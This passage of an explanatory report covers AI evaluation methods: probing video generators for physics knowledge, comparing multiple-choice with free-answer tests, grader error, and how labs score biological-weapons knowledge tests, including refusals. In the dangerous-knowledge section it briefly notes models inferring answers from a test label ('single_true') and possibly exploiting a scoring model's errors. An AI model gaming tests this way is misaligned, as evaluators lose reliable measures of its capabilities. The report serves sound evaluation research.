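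Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The best of the 12 models, Hunyuan T2V, had an average error rate of 43.6%, and the worst had 60.8%. Error rates varied widely between scenes. Wan 2.1 14B was wrong about pendulums 13.3% of the time and about draped cloth 62.9% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible motion is sometimes visually simpler, which would make its noise easier to predict.

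Models with lower error rates also tended to make videos that people rated as more physically plausible, with a rank correlation of 0.44. This is some evidence against the idea that generators have much physical knowledge that doesn't show in their videos, since their preferences and their videos tended to improve together.

Results from probes are more encouraging. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran three video generators backward from real clips to noise and probed their activations along the way. For the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, the probes distinguished possible from impossible clips 81.3% of the time on average. The same kind of probe scored 71.4% on V-JEPA 2, a model built to learn from video by prediction. It scored only 50% on the compressed video that the generators take as input, so the information must have emerged inside the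 generator.

In the *LikePhys* test, the same small Wan model had an error rate of 48.0%, barely better than guessing. That test used different clips, but the contrast resembles the one Gekhman and colleagues found with facts. As in their work, the probe had the advantage of labelled examples. Esmati and colleagues also caution that a successful probe doesn't show that a model represents physical laws.

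If a signal helps a generator make better videos, that is stronger evidence that the generator can use the signal. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) trained a small classifier on the activations of video generators, using people's ratings of whether videos looked physically right. At best, the classifier ranked a plausible video above an implausible one 68% of the time. This was still enough to steer a larger generator, CogVideoX-5B, toward substantially more plausible videos without retraining it. But some of the improvement came from the human ratings. *Proprio* (2026) avoids relying on such ratings by scoring videos with the generator's own errors in predicting noise, then uses the scores to select and refine the generator's output.

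### Details that the answering side misses

The image-generating side of a unified model can also contain information that would improve the model's answers. Ru, Lian and colleagues (*What Generation Knows*, 2026) gave six unified models 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one small respect, such as an object's color or position. They measured how much this difference changed each side's internal representation, and compared that with the change caused by a meaningless edit of the same size in the same place.

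The image-making side was more sensitive to the meaningful changes in all six models and for all four kinds of change, though its advantage was smallest for counting. Scrambling the layout of the pictures reduced the advantage, so it depended partly on where things were. The advantage may reflect better perception of fine detail more than deeper understanding, since a model needs to keep that detail to draw.

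Ru and colleagues then trained three models to use this information when answering questions. The models' average scores were 3.56 to 5.98 points higher than after ordinary training on the same data. Some of their wrong answers about pictures therefore concerned details that the image-generating part of the model had already encoded.

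## What one test format shows, and how to design better tests

Evaluators often have a score from one kind of test but want to know something broader, such as whether a model knows pharmacology or can review code. The score is direct evidence only of how well the model does in that test's format.

### What a score lets an evaluator conclude

Suppose a model picks the right option on 90% of a set of questions. Once an evaluator has ruled out guessing and clues in the options, they can conclude only that the model is good at picking the right option on similar questions, not that it could write the answers or catch someone else's mistake.

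A low score is harder to interpret, because the format may require skills the test isn't meant to measure. Hu and Frank distinguish these added demands from the difficulty of the tested skill itself. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Word problems also require reading, so a model that fails them may still be able to do the sums.

Models can also fail by refusing to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its safety tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. When OpenAI counted the model's 16 refusals as right answers, the score rose to 90.00%. The first score probably understates what the model knew, while the second is an upper limit because the model may not have known those 16 answers.

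To draw a conclusion about one format from results in another, an evaluator needs evidence that success in the two goes together. Mancoridis and colleagues compare language models with programs that classify X-rays. Nobody takes a high X-ray score as evidence that such a program understands vision in general, but people draw much broader conclusions about language models from their exam scores.

The best evidence comes from testing one model on the same content in both recognition and production formats. Similar average scores aren't enough, because the model could be getting different questions right in each format.

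### Writing the paired questions

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a model to answer staff questions about drug interactions and to check answers that staff have written. Only the first job requires the model to produce answers, so one score can't cover both. The intended use also determines how hard the test's wrong answers should be to spot. Researchers looking for a model's weaknesses might choose the most deceptive ones they can find, but the pharmacy should mostly use mistakes its staff could plausibly make.

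The evaluator then writes two versions of each question. In GapEval, the benchmark for image models, Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same picture and intent, as in "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him."

Some multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of these drugs is safe to take with warfarin?", can't be answered without their options. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to find such questions in a benchmark of hazardous biology knowledge. An evaluator who drops them should report how many, because the remaining questions may cover a narrower kind of knowledge. The model should also answer the multiple-choice and free-answer versions in separate sessions, so that the options can't help it write the free answer.

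Both versions need the same scoring standard. If a free answer has to name the drug and explain the interaction, while the multiple-choice version requires only a letter, that extra requirement alone could cause a gap. The evaluator can ask for an explanation in both versions or in neither. Requiring an explanation affects scores a lot. When Kong and colleagues required a sound reason for each verdict on a proof, the average rejection rate for flawed proofs fell by 12.3 points.

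The wrong options should include hard negatives, some taken from the model's own wrong answers and others written by staff or other models. The evaluator should report results for each source separately, since a model that catches others' mistakes may still miss its own.

A test can also give models clues that its designer didn't intend. One way to check for this is to train a small model on the answer options alone, as Chandak and colleagues did. OpenAI found another kind of clue in a test it is now retiring, in which a model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target. The instructions didn't say that only one was right, but some versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true".

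The correction for guessing depends on the type of multiple choice. In a virology test that OpenAI uses, each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no others. With four statements there are 15 possible selections, so a random selection is right about 7% of the time, and with ten statements this falls to 0.1%. This format makes guessing much less of a problem, and nobody has to grade free-form answers.

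For the checking job, the pharmacy should also show the model proposed answers one at a time, some right and some wrong. It should report how often the model accepts right answers separately from how often it rejects wrong ones, because rejecting a right answer wastes a pharmacist's time, while accepting a wrong one could harm a patient.

Finally, the evaluator should repeat the test with different prompts, option orders and amounts of reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of OpenAI's virology questions. After Anthropic updated its version of the test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these changes meaningful, but an evaluator who ran only one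 version might have concluded with some confidence that one model was better.

### Results from 200 questions

Suppose the pharmacy's model answers 200 paired questions, with four options in the multiple-choice version:

| | Writes the right answer | Doesn't write it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the right option | 140 | 36 | 176 |
| Picks a wrong option | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

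The model recognizes 88% of the answers and produces 75%. Correcting for the 25% chance of guessing right lowers its recognition score to (0.88 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 84%, so the gap shrinks from 13 points to 9.

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether a difference between paired results could be due to chance. It ignores the 154 questions on which the two formats agree. If the formats were equally hard, the other 46 should split about evenly between them. The test measures how far they are from an even split:

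(36 − 10)² / (36 + 10) = 14.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value this high about once in 8,000 tests.

But McNemar's test doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose the model could recognize only the 150 answers it can write and guessed on the other 50. It would get about 12 of those right by luck and make no mistakes on the 150. The statistic would then be 12² / 12 = 12, which looks like strong evidence of a gap that doesn't exist.

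One solution is to score each multiple-choice answer as 1 if it is right and −1/3 if it is wrong, so that guessing averages zero. The evaluator then subtracts the production score (1 or 0) for the same question. In this example, the average difference is 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 16. The model is probably better at recognizing these answers than at producing them, but the evidence is much weaker than it would appear from the 14.7 figure.

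In the table, the model writes the right answer 80% of the time (140 of 176) when it picks the right option, and 42% of the time (10 of 24) when it picks a wrong one. Across all the questions, it writes the right answer 75% of the time (150 of 200). Knowing that it succeeded on a multiple-choice question therefore adds little information about whether it could answer the same question without options.

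The evaluator should read all 46 mismatched questions, which takes an hour or two. Of the 36 where the model only recognized the answer, about 5 are probably lucky guesses. The 10 where it only produced the answer deserve particular attention because they could come from an error in the answer key, a second correct option, or a grader that accepted a wrong free answer.

### Using a model as the grader

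People or another model must grade the free answers, and grading errors can create a gap. Suppose the pharmacy's model could recognize 84% of the answers and also write 84% of them, but the grader misjudged 8% of the correct free answers and 8% of the incorrect ones. GapEval's grader has the same overall error rate. The production score would be about 79%, and the five-point gap would be due entirely to the grader.

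An evaluator should therefore test a grader on human-labeled answers like the ones it will grade. Skill at the task itself isn't a good substitute for this test, since models that wrote better proofs were only slightly better at judging them overall. A grader's accuracy also depends on what it is given. Unaided, gpt-oss-120b missed most flawed proofs. But it agreed with people 96.7% of the time when Kong and colleagues gave it experts' analyses and had it score how well other models' assessments matched them.

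If the evaluator knows a grader's acceptance rate on right answers (*a*) and its rejection rate on wrong answers (*r*), they can correct a model's score:

true share right = (share accepted + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1)

If the pharmacy's grader accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, a production score of 75% becomes 76.5% after correction. But the evaluator only has estimates of these rates. If the 90% comes from the grader rejecting 36 of 40 wrong answers, the true rejection rate could easily be from 77% to 96%. The corrected production score would then be between 72% and 78%, even if the acceptance rate were known exactly.

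Kong and colleagues' work on their own grader shows why tests should measure both how often a grader rejects flawed proofs and how often it accepts sound ones. At one stage, they trained it on more proofs that were hard to judge, most of them flawed. It then rejected 80% of flawed proofs, up from 72%, but accepted only 57% of sound ones, down from 66%. A test using only flawed proofs would have missed that drop. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data raised acceptance of sound proofs to 81%.

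A model shouldn't be the only grader of its own answers, because models are more likely to accept their own mistakes. Overlap between the graders and the models being tested can be hard to avoid. In GapEval, GPT-5 mini seems to have graded some of its own answers, although it had reference answers to compare them with. Kong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 approve the repaired proofs, and the finished grader then scored those two models. The scores may still be accurate, but the grader could have learned to overlook the same errors as the two models. Evaluators can check whether a grader favors any model by having people grade a sample of each model's answers.

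### Tests of dangerous knowledge

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Many of these tests have used multiple-choice or other questions that a program can grade. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an earlier analysis of companies' reports, found that such questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

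*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, acknowledges that a model may have memorized a fact without understanding it. It also acknowledges that the questions don't test whether a model would give a user helpful information at the right moment in planning an attack. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) adds that a multiple-choice score can measure hazardous knowledge without showing whether a model would refuse an open-ended request. It cites a study in which safety scores on identical items shifted by 5 to 20 points between formats.

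OpenAI has replaced multiple choice in one of its tests. It turned 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures into short-answer questions, which it calls "harder and more realistic". It doesn't give a multiple-choice score for the same questions, so readers can't tell how much the new format lowered the result. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on this test, ProtocolQA, and three others. The last column is a threshold based on experts' scores:

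| Test | Format | Score | Counting refusals as right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Select every true statement | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | Short answer | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on one short-answer test and above it on the other, so short-answer tests aren't always harder to pass. Using short answers also doesn't guarantee that a test will keep distinguishing between strong models. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may no longer do so, and one of them, TroubleshootingBench, uses short answers.

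Whether the model passes the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested GPT-6 Astra, leaves refused questions out of the score. If OpenAI counted 16 refusals as wrong, SecureBio's method would give 38 right answers out of 44, or 86%. The model would pass if refusals were left out or counted as right, but fail on its raw score. Anthropic avoids some of this problem by running many of its tests on a version of the tested model that has no safeguards.

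Google DeepMind uses both multiple-choice and open-ended tests. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the knowledge in the multiple-choice questions is "necessary, but not sufficient" to help someone cause harm, so a low score is only an indirect sign of lower risk. Gemini 3 Pro improved on one set of biology questions. But in open-ended tests, its answers were generally accurate but offered little that wasn't already on the web and lacked the detail that an attacker with limited resources would need. Google DeepMind concluded that the model hadn't reached its threshold for concern, which it could not have established from the multiple-choice results.

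Anthropic looks at longer tasks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and any of them can fail. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. But when biology experts worked with the model on realistic scenarios, they rated its help a median of 2 out of 4. Reviewers found scaling errors by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught its errors, while others carried them forward. A multiple-choice test can't reveal this problem because it involves no users whom the model could mislead.

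Open-ended tests have their own grading problems. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA sequences, partly because its automatic scoring may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that wouldn't. OpenAI is retiring a DNA design test for a related reason. Its test uses a second model to predict how well each design would work, so a high score could mean that the tested model has learned to exploit the second model's errors.

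Outside evaluators also combine formats. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes using both benchmarks and open-ended conversations. In another assessment, SecureBio found that frequent refusals limited what it could learn from a protein design task, so refusals can be a problem for other formats as well as question-and-answer tests.

Readers often can't judge how much the format affected a result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports from several companies and found that all were weak on giving example questions and describing the test conditions in detail.

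### When one format is enough

Testing everything in two formats takes a lot of grading. With 200 questions, four prompts, two reasoning settings and four repeats, a model writes 6,400 free answers. A person grading one per minute would need about 107 hours. A grading model would be faster, but if its errors are as large as the gap between recognition and production, the second format may add more noise than information.

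An evaluator could save money by using both formats on only a random sample of the questions, but the sample can't be very small. With 50 of the pharmacy's questions, the uncorrected 13-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

One test format is enough when it matches the intended use. If the pharmacy only wants the model to answer questions, it can test free answers and skip the multiple-choice version. If it only wants a checker, it needs just the acceptance and rejection rates. One format may also be enough if earlier paired tests on similar models showed that the two formats agree closely on individual questions.

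Multiple-choice tests can also serve as a quick early warning. A company can run them often during training and start slower tests when the score rises. This is reasonable if a model couldn't be dangerous without the knowledge in the questions, as Google DeepMind assumes. But refusals could keep the score low while the model's knowledge grows, so the company has to track them as well.

Testing in a second format is most useful when a model fails and someone has to decide how to fix it. If the pharmacy's model can recognize the drug interactions it fails to name, a search tool that suggests candidates might be enough. If it can't recognize them either, it may need a reference text that contains the answer.
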